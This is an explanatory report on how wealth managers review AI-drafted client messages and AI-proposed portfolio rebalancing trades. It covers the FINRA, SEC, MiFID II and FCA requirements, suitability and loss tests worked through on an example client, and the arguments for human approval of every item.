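# Human review of AI-drafted client messages and rebalancing recommendations in wealth management

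## What is reviewed, and what the rules require today

Wealth managers advise individuals and families on investments, run their portfolios and write to them about both. Many now use AI for part of this work. Language models draft the messages, and portfolio software, some of it built on the same models, proposes trades. In human-in-the-loop review, a person checks an AI output and can change or stop it before it takes effect. A firm that uses these tools has to decide which outputs to review, what triggers a review and who signs off.

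In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a firm is responsible for the messages it sends and the trades it makes, regardless of who or what drafted them. But few rules require a second person to review a given email or order before it goes out.

### An email and a trade

Suppose a 62-year-old client is two years from retirement and has $800,000 split evenly between shares and bonds. Her adviser, the person who looks after her and gives her advice, may work at a brokerage or an advisory firm. The firm keeps a risk profile for her, which records her risk tolerance (her willingness to bear losses) and her risk capacity (her financial ability to bear them). The two can differ, because someone who will soon live off her savings may be calm about losses she cannot afford. Shares then fall 12 percent in a month while bond prices stay flat, which reduces her portfolio to $752,000,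 and she writes to ask whether she should worry.

An adviser uses a tool to draft a reply to a client's message. The tool draws on the message, the client's holdings and the notes of her last meeting. It writes four paragraphs explaining that the market is down 12 percent, her portfolio is down 6 percent, her plan allows for falls of this size, and she need not act. The adviser reads the draft, corrects any errors or clumsy wording, and sends it. The firm archives a copy, and a note goes into the client file.

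Most errors that can occur in a drafted message are confined to single sentences. A sentence may list last week's holdings, or it may promise something nobody can guarantee, such as "Your portfolio will recover before you retire." Adding "This is a good moment to add to shares" turns a reassuring note into an investment recommendation, which is subject to a different body of law. How much the adviser's review helps depends on the detection rate, the share of faulty items under review that the reviewer catches. A fluent draft can lower that rate through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

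The trade proposal starts from the same fall in share prices. Rebalancing software takes in her holdings, current prices, her target mix and her risk profile. Shares now make up 46.8 percent of the portfolio. Suppose the firm must act only when that figure leaves a range of 45 to 55 percent, so no trade is required. The software still proposes raising shares to 60 percent, with a short rationale about lower prices, which would mean moving about $99,000 out of bonds. Rebalancing covers trades to a new target mix as well as trades back to the existing one. This proposal would change her target two years before she stops earning.

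Someone at the firm then checks the proposal for suitability, the requirement that advice fit the client's goals, circumstances and risk profile. If it passes, the client approves it or, in some accounts, the firm proceeds without asking. The firm then places the orders and files the confirmations, ideally with the reason for the trade and the name of the reviewer who approved it. An adviser can correct a bad email by sending another, but reversing a bad trade means trading again at the new market price, sometimes with a tax bill.

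Either way, a review threshold determines when the output goes to a person or is passed on to someone more senior. The threshold is a written condition, such as a draft naming a security or a proposal moving more than a tenth of the portfolio (this one would move 13 percent).

### What firms use now

The email case closely resembles a tool advisers already have, Morgan Stanley's Debrief, which was announced in 2024. According to ABA Banking Journal's *The AI-agent era in financial services is just beginning* (2026), Debrief takes notes in client meetings with the client's consent, picks out action items, summarises the key points, drafts an email for the adviser to edit and send, and saves a note in the firm's client database. In this design the adviser is the reviewer, and the email reaches the client only if the adviser sends it. Raymond James, another large US firm, uses meeting summaries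 to feed its own client database and draft recap emails.

That arrangement can miss errors in the meeting notes. Rich Chen, a lawyer who advises investment firms, warns in a guest post for the adviser site Kitces.com that AI notetakers can attribute words to the wrong speaker, misread tone or drop important context. If the notes record that the client "is comfortable with more risk" when it was her husband who said so, the email will repeat the mistake, and an adviser who checks it only against the notes won't catch it. Chen recommends that firms keep the full transcript and the audio, and that someone who attended the meeting check the summary.

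Planning and portfolio tools are less visible from outside. The ABA Banking Journal article lists planning support, plan reviews and rebalancing among the recurring uses of first-generation tools. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerages, sorts its members' uses of generative AI into 14 categories, which a law-firm alert in the National Law Review reproduces. Both of the opening cases fit the list, one under content generation and drafting and the other under personalization and recommendation. FINRA's *2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, the latest edition, ranks summarization and information extraction as the most common use and describes firms as focused on internal efficiency.

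Client-facing assistants go a step further and reply to clients without an adviser. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, cites a Reuters report of July 13, 2026 that Morgan Stanley planned to test digital assistants that would deal with wealth management clients at all hours. Nobody reviews such an assistant's messages before the client sees them unless the firm builds in a stopping point, such as handing the conversation to a person whenever the client asks what to buy. Otherwise, the firm can only review the conversation afterwards.

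It is hard to establish how often AI has moved from notes into advice itself. In Advisor Perspectives, Dan Zimon reports a 2026 study of Form ADV records from 35 US advisory firms. Form ADV is the disclosure form that these firms file with regulators. The researchers retrieved the records in July 2026. The sample was not random, because they picked 28 of the 35 firms for having a current brochure that addressed AI. Of those 28, 11 described AI use in recommendation, rating, allocation or portfolio construction. Another 13 described it in operations, client service or research support, and 4 discussed only AI's risks or a possible future use.

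Zimon cautions that these counts cannot show how common AI is among advisory firms. The counts also depend on what firms chose to disclose in their brochures, which may be more or less than what their advisers do. Zimon builds decision-documentation tools for advisory teams, so he has something to sell to readers who worry about the gap. Still, 11 of 28 is enough to show that the rebalancing case is not hypothetical, since some firms tell their regulator in writing that AI plays a part in choosing investments.

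Brochures will also omit the informal use that Zimon calls shadow AI, where an adviser asks ChatGPT to test a recommendation before a meeting or tidy the rationale in a client note, and keeps no record of it. He gives no figures for this use, but it matters for any review scheme because a firm can only set thresholds for outputs it knows about.

### Who approves the trade

Whether a person reviews the rebalancing proposal before execution depends heavily on the type of account. In a non-discretionary account, the client approves each trade. The adviser presents the move to 60 percent shares, quite possibly in an email that AI also drafted, and the client accepts or rejects it. This is a human check of a sort, but the client has the least information and pays the adviser so that she doesn't have to judge such things alone.

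In a discretionary account, the client signs an authority once, and the firm then trades within the agreed mandate without asking each time. Automated services (robo-advisers) have rebalanced client portfolios on this basis for more than a decade. The firm's reviewer is the last person who could stop an order, and if the firm has no reviewer, the software's trades reach the market without any human check. A trade that stays within the mandate and the permitted range raises few questions. Moving a client from 50 to 60 percent shares may exceed what she authorised, in which case the firm needs her approval even if the software recommended the change.

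For the two opening cases the rules come out roughly as follows.

| | US brokerage | US advisory firm | EU or UK firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to one client | Firm sets its own risk-based review; no approval before sending | No approval rule; anti-fraud, compliance and record duties | No approval rule; the message must be fair, clear and not misleading |
| Same email to 300 clients | A qualified supervisor approves it first, with exceptions | Marketing Rule, if the email seeks business | Same content standard |
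| Trade that the client approves | Best-interest duty; risk-based supervisory review of trades | Fiduciary duty | Suitability assessment, and a written statement before the trade |
| Trade under discretion | A supervisor promptly approves each order in writing | Fiduciary duty and the terms of the mandate | Suitability assessment and periodic reports |

### US brokerages

FINRA's Rule 2210 governs what brokerages write to the public. All of it must be fair and balanced, with no false, exaggerated or promissory claims. A written communication to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication, and a principal must approve it before the firm first uses it. A principal is a person at the brokerage who is registered and qualified to supervise others and approve their work. A written communication to 25 or fewer retail customers in the same period is correspondence, which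 does not require pre-use approval.

The reassuring email to one client is therefore correspondence, as is nearly everything else an adviser writes to a single household, even if a language model wrote the draft. In Regulatory Notice 26-14, FINRA (2026) repeats that members are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI tool generates them, and adds that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the rule's categories.

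Rule 3110, the general supervision rule, applies to correspondence. A brokerage must have written procedures for reviewing correspondence, and it can set the depth of review by risk. If it does not review everything before use, it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor whether people follow them. The record of each review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on significant problems. Merely opening a message does not count as review. Many firms use software to flag certain words in emails that have already been sent, and a supervisor reads the flagged emails plus a sample. If a client reads the promise of recovery on Monday and a supervisor finds it on Thursday, the review has not protected that client. For most of these emails, the only human review before sending is the adviser's own reading, which neither rule specifically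 requires.

Sending the email to 300 clients makes it a retail communication, which a principal must approve unless an exception applies. One exception covers communications that make no financial or investment recommendation and do not promote the firm's products or services. An email that only describes the month's market moves might qualify, but adding a paragraph about how well the firm's portfolios are holding up would probably disqualify it.

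AI also makes it harder to determine how many people have received the same message. If one prompt produces 300 emails with different wording, a firm could argue that it has sent 300 items of correspondence, or it could treat the batch as one retail communication, because the definition does not specify how similar two messages must be to count as the same one. A cautious firm would get approval before sending the emails. FINRA acknowledges in the notice that the requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated messages. It has proposed ending mandatory pre-use approval, but the proposal has not yet been adopted.

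Incoming mail matters too, because the client's anxious message might be a complaint ("you told me this was safe"). The National Law Review alert raises the case of a tool that replies on its own to a complaint the employee has no authority to answer. Under the alert's reading of Rule 3110, a firm that discovers material problems of this kind must establish their cause, their extent and any harm to customers.

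For the trade, the main rule is Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. When a brokerage recommends a securities transaction or strategy to a retail customer, it must act in her best interest at that time and must not put its own interest ahead of hers. Under the rule's duty of care, the firm must understand the risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends and have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation suits this customer, given her age, finances, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. A series of trades must also not be excessive when taken together.

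The regulation covers more of the email case than it first appears to. Whether a message counts as a recommendation depends on the facts. It is more likely to count the more closely it fits one person's situation and the more it reads as a call to act, so personalising a draft makes it more likely to count. Even telling the client that she need not act can count, because an explicit recommendation to hold is still a recommendation. Yet the regulation does not require a second person to check the advice before the client hears it. The requirement for a second person's review comes from Rule 3110, under which a principal reviews the firm's securities transactions, again on a risk basis and often after execution. The requirement is stricter for discretionary orders. FINRA's Rule 3260 requires a designated supervisor to approve each one promptly in writing, though "promptly" allows approval after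 the trade.

### US advisory firms

Firms registered as investment advisers answer to the SEC or to state regulators, and they have no equivalent of the pre-use approval requirement for broker-dealers. They owe clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act, which requires them to give advice with care and in the client's best interest, and to be open about conflicts. Many large wealth managers are registered as both, so the rules that apply to an adviser may depend on the account.

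An unchecked AI draft is most likely to hurt such a firm by making a false statement. Chen explains that the Act's anti-fraud section covers negligent misstatements as well as deliberate ones, so a firm can break the law by taking less care than a reasonable adviser would. No regulator has yet tested this in a case about an AI tool. Chen, a lawyer, thinks it reasonable to assume that the SEC would expect firms to verify AI outputs before using them, which is a sensible forecast. The separate Marketing Rule will seldom apply to a one-to-one email about a market fall, because it covers advertisements, which Chen summarizes as communications to more than one person that aim to attract clients or investors.

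The compliance rule, Rule 206(4)-7, requires firms to write procedures reasonably designed for their own business and to review them every year. Each firm therefore has wide freedom over human review, but examiners can hold it to whatever it writes down. Zimon gives the example of a firm whose manual bans generative AI while its advisers use it weekly. When an examiner asks those advisers how they work, their honest answers show that the compliance program doesn't match the firm's practice.

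The recordkeeping requirements are the least settled. Rule 204-2 obliges advisory firms to keep written communications about recommendations and advice, which plainly include the sent email. It is less clear whether they include the prompt and the discarded drafts. Chen advises firms to keep both prompts and outputs from any material interaction, while Zimon says only that the firm must determine whether they are records. Saurack, writing about brokerages, lists the same question among those that firms have to confront by themselves. Failing to keep required records can be expensive. By Zimon's count, the SEC's campaign against business messages on unarchived channels such as WhatsApp has produced more than $2 billion in penalties since December 2021, including $6.5 million from one stand-alone advisory firm, Senvest Management. Keeping the drafts seems safer, and without the original draft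 nobody can later tell what the adviser changed.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law emphasizes the suitability assessment. Under MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, a firm that gives investment advice or manages portfolios must first learn about the client's knowledge and experience, finances (including ability to bear losses), and objectives (including risk tolerance). When it advises a retail client, it must also provide a written statement, normally before the trade, that sets out the advice and explains how it suits the client.

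The detailed regulation under the directive keeps a firm fully responsible for the suitability assessment when an automated or semi-automated system provides any part of the advice or portfolio management. Before a firm switches a client from one investment to another, it must also analyse the costs and benefits and be able to show that the benefits are greater. This rule covers the rebalancing case, because selling $99,000 of bonds to buy shares is such a switch. A firm can meet all of these duties with an automated assessment, and none of them requires a named human reviewer.

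The EU's AI Act does not fill that gap for these two cases. It explicitly requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not include investment advice or portfolio management. The list includes two uses from finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A wealth manager could still come within the list, for example if it used AI to decide whether to lend to a client against her portfolio. A client-facing assistant also has to meet the Act's separate transparency duty, which is to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system.

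The UK's suitability rules come from the same EU text and keep its core. The overarching Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In October 2026 the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*. The examples create no new rules, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains, but they show how the FCA interprets the existing ones. The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful and criticises firms that treat it as a box-ticking exercise. It also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, which left no clear route for escalating problems when risks emerged.

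Two of the FCA's examples are close to client messaging. One firm used AI to refine its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it. Another, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), kept a live list of vulnerability signals that its chatbot used to flag people who might need a human adviser. The list served as a threshold for human review. The FCA also expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. According to lawyers' commentary in Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm with limited AI autonomy and extensive human involvement may be able to treat its use as fairly low risk, but the regulator is likely to expect more as autonomy grows. On that reading, a firm faces fewer other demands if an adviser actually edits every draft.

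### What examiners are looking for

American regulators are also relying on existing rules. In 2023 the SEC proposed a dedicated rule on "predictive data analytics" that would have covered even some spreadsheets, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, as Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026) recounts. Without that rule, the SEC oversees firms' use of AI through examinations. On October 23, 2026, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, which cover more than 34,000 registered firms and other bodies and refer to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order. WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) reports that examiners are stepping up efforts to understand how generative AI in core business functions affects outcomes, and whether firms still meet their existing "technology-neutral" obligations.

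National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* sets out the priority most relevant to rebalancing, which is that examiners will assess whether algorithms lead to advice or recommendations consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies. They will also compare what firms tell investors about their AI with how they operate and control it. If a firm's brochure promises human review of every recommendation, examiners can therefore check whether that review happens. For advisory firms, Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026) lists the factors that examiners expect advice to take into account, including liquidity, volatility, time horizon and exit costs. The proposal to put 60 percent of a near-retiree's savings into shares, with its short rationale about lower prices, would address few of these factors.

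Brokerages also have FINRA's oversight report, which names AI agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk. *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem* (Sagalow, 2026) reports a survey in which 85 percent of responding firms called AI a top compliance priority, compared with 37 percent for cybersecurity. But few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026).

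## How a rebalancing proposal is tested against the client's risk profile

A firm tests a rebalancing proposal against the target mix it derived from the client's risk profile, the permitted range around that target, and its rule for when to trade. An error can enter when the firm sets any of these, and correcting the trade won't fix it.

### From a questionnaire to a target mix

The profile usually starts with a questionnaire. The broker Charles Schwab publishes one with seven questions. Two cover when the client will need the money and over how many years she will spend it. The other five cover her investment knowledge, her willingness to take risk, what she has owned before, how she would react to a loss, and which outcomes she would accept. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) explain in *Investor risk profiles of large language models* that the answers give one score for time horizon and one for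 risk tolerance, and that clients who score higher on both go into a more aggressive category. None of the questions covers income or wealth, so the profile reflects risk capacity mainly through the time horizon.

Firms then match the result to an asset mix. Merrill, the wealth management arm of Bank of America, recommends a target mix based on risk tolerance and time horizon. Its advisers consider liquidity needs and the client's objective later, when they choose the investments. At Edward Jones (2025), another large US firm, clients in one fund program choose among six portfolio objectives, from "Income Focus" to "All-Equity Focus", and the objective determines the target ranges. Clients may take more or less risk than the firm recommends.

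The automated adviser Betterment adjusts its recommended investment mix as a goal's date approaches. According to its *Rebalancing and Auto-Adjust Disclosure*, the mix for a retirement goal starts at 90 percent shares with 20 or more years to go and falls to 56 percent at retirement age, while the mix for a major purchase ends at zero percent shares. A client saving for both should have two different targets, so a reviewer has to know which goal an account serves before judging its mix.

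### Ranges and triggers

Price changes shift a portfolio's mix every day, so a target without a range around it would mean constant trading. This range, or band, can be absolute or relative. *Finding Your Balance*, by the US fund manager Dimensional, gives an example of an absolute band of 5 percentage points around a 60/40 mix of shares and bonds, where the investor trades when shares go above 65 percent or below 55 percent. A relative band is a fraction of the target. *Opportunistic Rebalancing* (Daryanani, 2008) gives the example of a holding with a 20 percent target and a 10 percent relative band, which can move between 18 and 22 percent.

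A policy that only says "10 percent" is ambiguous, because for a 60 percent target it could mean 50 to 70 percent (an absolute band) or 54 to 66 percent (a relative band). Relative bands work better for small holdings. A 5-point absolute band around a 5 percent commodities holding runs from zero to 10 percent, so the holding could disappear without triggering a trade.

Some firms publish how far a portfolio may drift from its target before they rebalance it. Betterment's *How and when will my portfolio be rebalanced?* defines drift as half the sum of each asset class's deviation from its target, ignoring signs, so a 60/40 portfolio that has moved to 65/35 has drifted by 5 percent. The default tolerance is generally 3 percent, but 7 percent for the firm's crypto portfolio and the custom portfolios it manages. Betterment usually measures six classes, such as US shares and international bonds,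 so its formula also counts a shift from US to foreign shares that leaves the total in shares unchanged. Vanguard (2025) uses a threshold of 2 percentage points in its target-date funds, which are ready-made retirement portfolios, and trades back only to 1.75 points from the target.

A date, a range or both can trigger a trade. Under a date rule, the firm restores the target every quarter or every year regardless of drift. Under a range rule, it monitors the mix continuously and trades when a holding leaves its range. Under a combined rule, it checks on set dates and trades only if the mix is outside the range. In a 2005 survey of more than 100 wealth management firms by Daryanani and the Financial Planning Association, over 85 percent preferred quarterly, half-yearly or annual rebalancing. Although that survey is old, the Edward Jones program still includes an annual rebalancing feature,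 and Raymond James' *Rebalancing* (2020) calls annual the most common interval.

Researchers disagree about the best rule for when to rebalance. Daryanani tested 49 combinations of band width and checking interval on market data from 1992 to 2004. Relative bands of 20 percent gave about twice the return benefit when checked at least every two weeks as when checked once a year. These results cover only one thirteen-year period, and Daryanani was responsible for rebalancing products at the broker TD Ameritrade. Zhang, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2022) simulated many possible return paths in *Rational rebalancing*, a Vanguard study. They concluded that annual rebalancing suits most investors best, with an advantage of 0.06 to 0.14 percent a year over quarterly checks with a 5 percent threshold.

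Two years later Vanguard seemed to favour ranges. Zhang, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2024) found in *The rebalancing edge* that a 2-point threshold with daily monitoring beat monthly and quarterly rebalancing for target-date funds. The two results are compatible, because the later study compares ranges with frequent rebalancing dates and models large funds whose own trades push up their costs.

Using US data from 1979 to 2019, Dimensional found no evidence that any rebalancing rule reliably raises expected returns. It argues that portfolios rebalanced less often tend to earn more because they drift towards shares. In the 2022 Vanguard study, which fits this explanation, Zhang and colleagues attribute 85 to 92 percent of the advantage of annual over monthly rebalancing to market-driven causes, such as the extra return on shares, and the rest to lower trading costs. Dimensional points out that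 if a client ought to hold more shares, her target should already include them. This seems the right approach for a suitability check, because the extra return from drift comes with risk the client never agreed to.

Ranges are clearly better than fixed schedules at controlling that drift. In the later study, Zhang and colleagues calculated that a 60/40 portfolio could have been 7 points off target in March 2020 under monthly rebalancing and 10 points off under quarterly rebalancing. The daily 2-point threshold would have kept it within about 2 points.

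### Three kinds of departure

The simplest departure is a trade that leaves the portfolio outside its permitted range. The profile and the target are fine, but the trade is too big or in the wrong direction. The reviewer can reject the trade or reduce its size until the resulting mix is within the range. Sometimes there is a good reason to stay outside the range for a while, such as spreading a large taxable gain over two years, and this requires a written exception with an end date.

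A portfolio can also match a target that does not fit the client's risk profile. Suppose a client is very comfortable with risk but needs most of the money in three years, and her target is 80 percent shares. Trades that move her portfolio toward that target will pass every range test, even though the target is too risky for money she needs so soon.

Language models may rely too heavily on clients' self-reported risk tolerance. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models for portfolios for 1,000 invented client profiles, then fitted simpler statistical models to find which client details predicted the allocations. For most of the OpenAI models, self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight. Age and time horizon mattered much less, and income hardly at all. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, weighted the details more evenly.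 Ross and Lo warn that spot checks of single recommendations will rarely expose the problem, because each one looks plausible by itself.

The remedy is to stop trading towards the target and derive it again from the whole profile. If software assigned the target, other clients who gave the same combination of answers probably have the same problem, so the firm should check their targets too.

Finally, a proposal may be right only if the profile changes, for example because the client has inherited money or told her adviser that she now wants more risk. The proposal may well be good, but before trading, the firm has to talk to her, then update the profile, then set a new target. If someone edits the profile afterwards to match the trade, the test is worthless. Edward Jones can't change a client's portfolio objective without her instruction, and she must meet her adviser to choose a new one.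 Betterment does change targets without a meeting, but only for clients who accepted its recommended mix and left the feature on, and only towards lower risk as the date of the goal approaches. The reason given for the 60 percent proposal in the opening case was a fall in share prices, which doesn't change the client's profile.

### A worked example

Another example is a client with $800,000 and a target of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. Her permitted range is 55 to 65 percent in shares. Her profile also sets a loss limit of 25 percent, the most she could lose without having to change her plans. The portfolio is on target, with $480,000 in shares and $320,000 in bonds. An AI tool proposes a mix of 75 percent shares and 25 percent bonds, which means selling $120,000 of bonds to buy shares.

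The range test is a single comparison, and the proposal fails it because 75 percent is above the upper limit of 65 percent. The test works only if the firm uses the range on file. If the tool records 75 percent as the new target and the system then sets a new range of 5 points either side, the range becomes 70 to 80 percent and the trade passes.

The next test estimates how much more the portfolio would swing. Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns. For two assets it is

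volatility = √( w²s² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rsb )

where w is the fraction in shares, s and b are the volatilities of shares and bonds, and r is the correlation between them. Assume 16 percent for shares, 6 percent for bonds and a correlation of 0.2. Working in percentage points, the 60/40 mix gives √(92.2 + 5.8 + 9.2), or about 10.4 percent. The 75/25 mix gives √(144.0 + 2.3 + 7.2), or about 12.4 percent. The portfolio would swing about a fifth more, nearly all of it because of the shares.

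Volatility does not measure how much the client could lose. If returns followed a normal distribution with an average of zero, the chance of losing more than 25 percent in a year would rise from about 0.8 percent to 2.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues note in the 2022 study that extreme returns occur more often than a normal distribution implies, so both figures are probably too low.

A loss test is easier to explain and harder to argue with. Suppose shares fall 35 percent and bonds fall 5 percent:

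- 60/40: 0.60 × 35 + 0.40 × 5 = 23 percent, or $184,000
- 75/25: 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 5 = 27.5 percent, or $220,000

In this scenario, the proposed 75/25 mix would exceed the client's loss limit of 25 percent, or $200,000, but her current mix would not. The limit corresponds to about 67 percent in shares. At 65 percent, the top of her range, she would lose 24.5 percent, so her range is consistent with the limit. A reviewer could make the proposal pass both tests by trimming it to 65 percent, but the portfolio was already on target and the tool has given no reason for any trade. The 75/25 mix would make sense only for a client with a higher loss limit, so a conversation about her profile has to come before any move to that mix.

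The answer depends heavily on the scenario. Zhang and colleagues also list the worst calendar-year loss since 1926 for each mix of US shares and bonds. A 50/50 mix lost 22.5 percent, 60/40 lost 26.6 percent, 70/30 lost 30.7 percent and 80/20 lost 34.9 percent. By that measure, this client's existing target exceeds her limit, and she should hold no more than about 56 percent in shares. Both the target and the proposed trade would then be unsuitable. The firm therefore needs to choose and record the scenario in advance, because anyone who can pick it afterwards can make most proposals pass.

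### Tests that the mix leaves out

A concentration test limits how much of the portfolio any single security, sector or issuer can make up. The split between shares and bonds doesn't show this concentration. If the tool put the whole $120,000 into one technology fund, that fund would make up 15 percent of the portfolio, yet the calculations above would give the same results as for a global index fund. The test should also cover the client's other accounts, where she may hold shares in her employer. Edward Jones runs such checks on international exposure and on overconcentration in single securities.

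Liquidity depends on what the client can sell and when she will need to sell it. If she withdraws $40,000 a year, her $320,000 in bonds would last eight years before she had to sell any shares. The $200,000 left in bonds after the trade would last five. A reviewer who sees only "75/25" would not know to ask whether five years is enough, which is a judgement for her adviser.

The tax test estimates the gain that the sale would realise. Betterment's platform lets advisers cap the gains that a household or account realises in a year, and it checks every automated rebalancing decision against the cap, according to a Betterment training session. Such a cap can conflict with the permitted range when the portfolio can return to that range only by selling shares at a large profit. The firm should decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

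Turnover tests add up trades over time. This proposal moves 15 percent of the portfolio at once, which most firms would notice. Five proposals of 3 points each would reach the same mix, but each could fall below a per-trade review threshold, so the firm should also measure total turnover over the past twelve months. Timing also affects cost. Trading costs can rise tenfold in market turmoil, according to Zhang and colleagues' 2022 study, and turmoil is also when portfolios are most likely to leave their ranges.

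All of these tests rely on client data that may be old or missing. A four-year-old profile may predate the client's retirement, so every input needs a date and a maximum age set by the firm. Missing data is a particular concern with language models, which may fill gaps without flagging them. Cho and colleagues gave three models from 2024 the Schwab questionnaire 100 times each, with only the instruction to answer as an individual investor. GPT-4o's answers scored as moderately aggressive, and those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 as moderate. When the prompt gave an age, GPT-4o's average risk score was 29.9 for an investor in her twenties and 19.9 for one in her fifties.

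The models answered as investors rather than advisers, and all three are now old. The experiment still suggests that a model without a client profile will use its own, and that a missing date of birth could make a real difference. It is safer to block the proposal until someone fills in any missing or expired field, even though fresh answers are noisy too.

### When the software proposes nothing

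A portfolio can drift outside the client's risk profile even when there is no proposal to test. If the same client's shares rise 40 percent while her bonds stay flat, and nobody trades, her shares are worth $672,000 in a $992,000 portfolio. That is about 68 percent, which is outside her range. In the scenario used earlier, she would now lose 25.3 percent, which also exceeds her loss limit. If the AI tool proposes nothing, the reviewer has nothing to review. Even a reviewer with a perfect detection rate would miss this case, because that rate counts only the items that reach review.

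Without rebalancing, a portfolio can drift far from its target allocation over time. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a 60/40 portfolio from the end of 1989, if never rebalanced, would have held 80 percent in shares by the end of 2021.

Sensible design choices in rebalancing software can leave a client outside her range with no proposal for anyone to review. The annual rebalancing date may be months away, or a tax cap may block the sale. Betterment discloses that it does not guarantee it will evaluate every account on a given day, and that it may postpone rebalancing when extreme markets produce heavy trading. When an adviser builds a model out of whole portfolios, Betterment measures only the weight of each component, so the holdings inside a component can drift without triggering a rebalance. A client's trades in her own self-directed account can also prevent a rebalance, for tax reasons.

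Regulators can treat a failure to warn clients as a violation. Merrill (2025) reports in a client brochure that the SEC issued an order against it in September 2024 over events from 2016 to 2018. The SEC found that Merrill had not adequately told certain clients that they were over-exposed to an options strategy run by an outside manager. Merrill paid $2.8 million in disgorgement and interest and a $1 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The order concerned warnings to clients rather than AI, but a firm that reviews only what its software proposes could also fail to warn clients who are over-exposed.

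To catch the missed case, the firm has to run the range and loss tests on every account on a schedule, whether or not there is a proposal. A separate program with its own feed of holdings and prices is better for this, since a data error that keeps the proposing tool from flagging an account could otherwise affect the check too. The program lists the accounts that are outside their range with no trade pending and how long each has been there. Someone then has to decide how far to trade back. For this client, returning to 60 percent would mean selling $76,800 of shares. Stopping at the 65 percent edge would mean selling $27,200, with less tax but less room before the next breach. A daily check would have flagged her account when her shares had gained about 24 percent, before she crossed her loss limit at a gain of about 33 percent.

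## The case for human approval of every item

On the strictest view, a firm may use AI to draft as many client messages and trade recommendations as it wants, but a named person must approve each message before it reaches a client and each trade before it executes.

No US, EU or UK rule on client messages and trades requires human approval of every item. The closest is FINRA's requirement that firms approve retail communications before use, which FINRA has proposed to relax. That change would still need a separate rule filing and the SEC's approval (Mondaq, *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review*).

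Much of the reasoning for requiring human approval of every item comes from two groups that want tougher supervision of brokerages. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA) represents state securities regulators, and the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA) represents lawyers who act for investors in disputes with the industry. Both wrote to FINRA in July 2025, when it was reviewing its rules for the modern workplace. NASAA (2025) argued that FINRA should stop firms from relying too heavily on technology to supervise their staff. PIABA (2025) wanted firms to review more than a sample of their electronic correspondence. Neither group went as far as asking for human approval of every item. NASAA even assumed that chatbots would answer customers directly, since it asked firms to keep records of those exchanges.

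### Who approves what

For a message to one client, the approver is usually that client's adviser. This adds little work where the adviser already reads and edits each draft, as with Morgan Stanley's Debrief, and the strict rule would make that review mandatory before sending. But it doesn't protect against a dishonest adviser. PIABA cites a 2000 disciplinary decision in which FINRA's predecessor found that supervisors cannot rely on a broker's unverified word. A stricter version therefore adds a second approver, which means everything must be read twice.

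A principal would approve each mass message. Today's rule has exceptions, including one for certain posts on interactive online forums, and the strict position would remove them for anything AI wrote. How a firm classifies 300 differently worded emails from one prompt would also matter less, because someone would have to approve all 300 either way. The classification would only determine whether the adviser or a principal approves them.

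A trade requires the client's explicit approval. PIABA argues that negative consent letters, which treat a client's silence as agreement, should be the exception for account activity. It also wants FINRA to encourage firms and customers to agree on code phrases or other proof of authorisation that technology cannot fake. But a client can knowingly approve a bad trade because the email recommending it was persuasive, so the strict position also requires someone at the firm to approve the proposal before she sees it.

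Requiring human approval of every item is harder to apply to discretionary accounts. If the client must approve every trade, the account is no longer discretionary. If an employee must approve every order before execution, the firm goes beyond FINRA's Rule 3260, which allows approval shortly afterwards. Robo-advisers, which trade without such approval, often use simple formulas, so anyone who proposes the requirement has to explain which trades count as "AI-proposed". A live chatbot could hardly operate under the requirement, because the client would have to wait for a person to approve each reply.

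### From locked draft to stored record

The workflow starts by restricting the software's permissions. The drafting tool can save messages to a queue but not send them, and the rebalancing software can save proposals but not place orders. A written policy against unapproved sending is weaker, because a single automatic reply that somebody forgot to switch off would get around it.

The reviewer then sees the item beside its source material. For the email to the 62-year-old client in the opening case, this is her message, the dated record of her holdings and the transcript of her last meeting. Each figure in the draft links to its source, so the adviser can check "down 6 percent" against the $800,000 and $752,000 on file. For the proposed move to 60 percent shares, the screen shows her target, her permitted range, the results of the range and loss tests, and the date of her risk profile. All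 of this has to come straight from the firm's records, because a reviewer given the tool's own summary of her profile would only be comparing the tool's output with more of its own output.

The reviewer can edit the item, reject it or send it back. Any edit creates a new version, which needs its own approval. For example, if the reviewer deletes "This is a good moment to add to shares" and asks the tool to smooth the paragraph, the tool may put a similar sentence back, so the reviewer has to read the paragraph again. Likewise, if the reviewer cuts the proposed allocation to shares from 60 percent to 55, the software has to rerun the tests and correct the rationale that the client will read.

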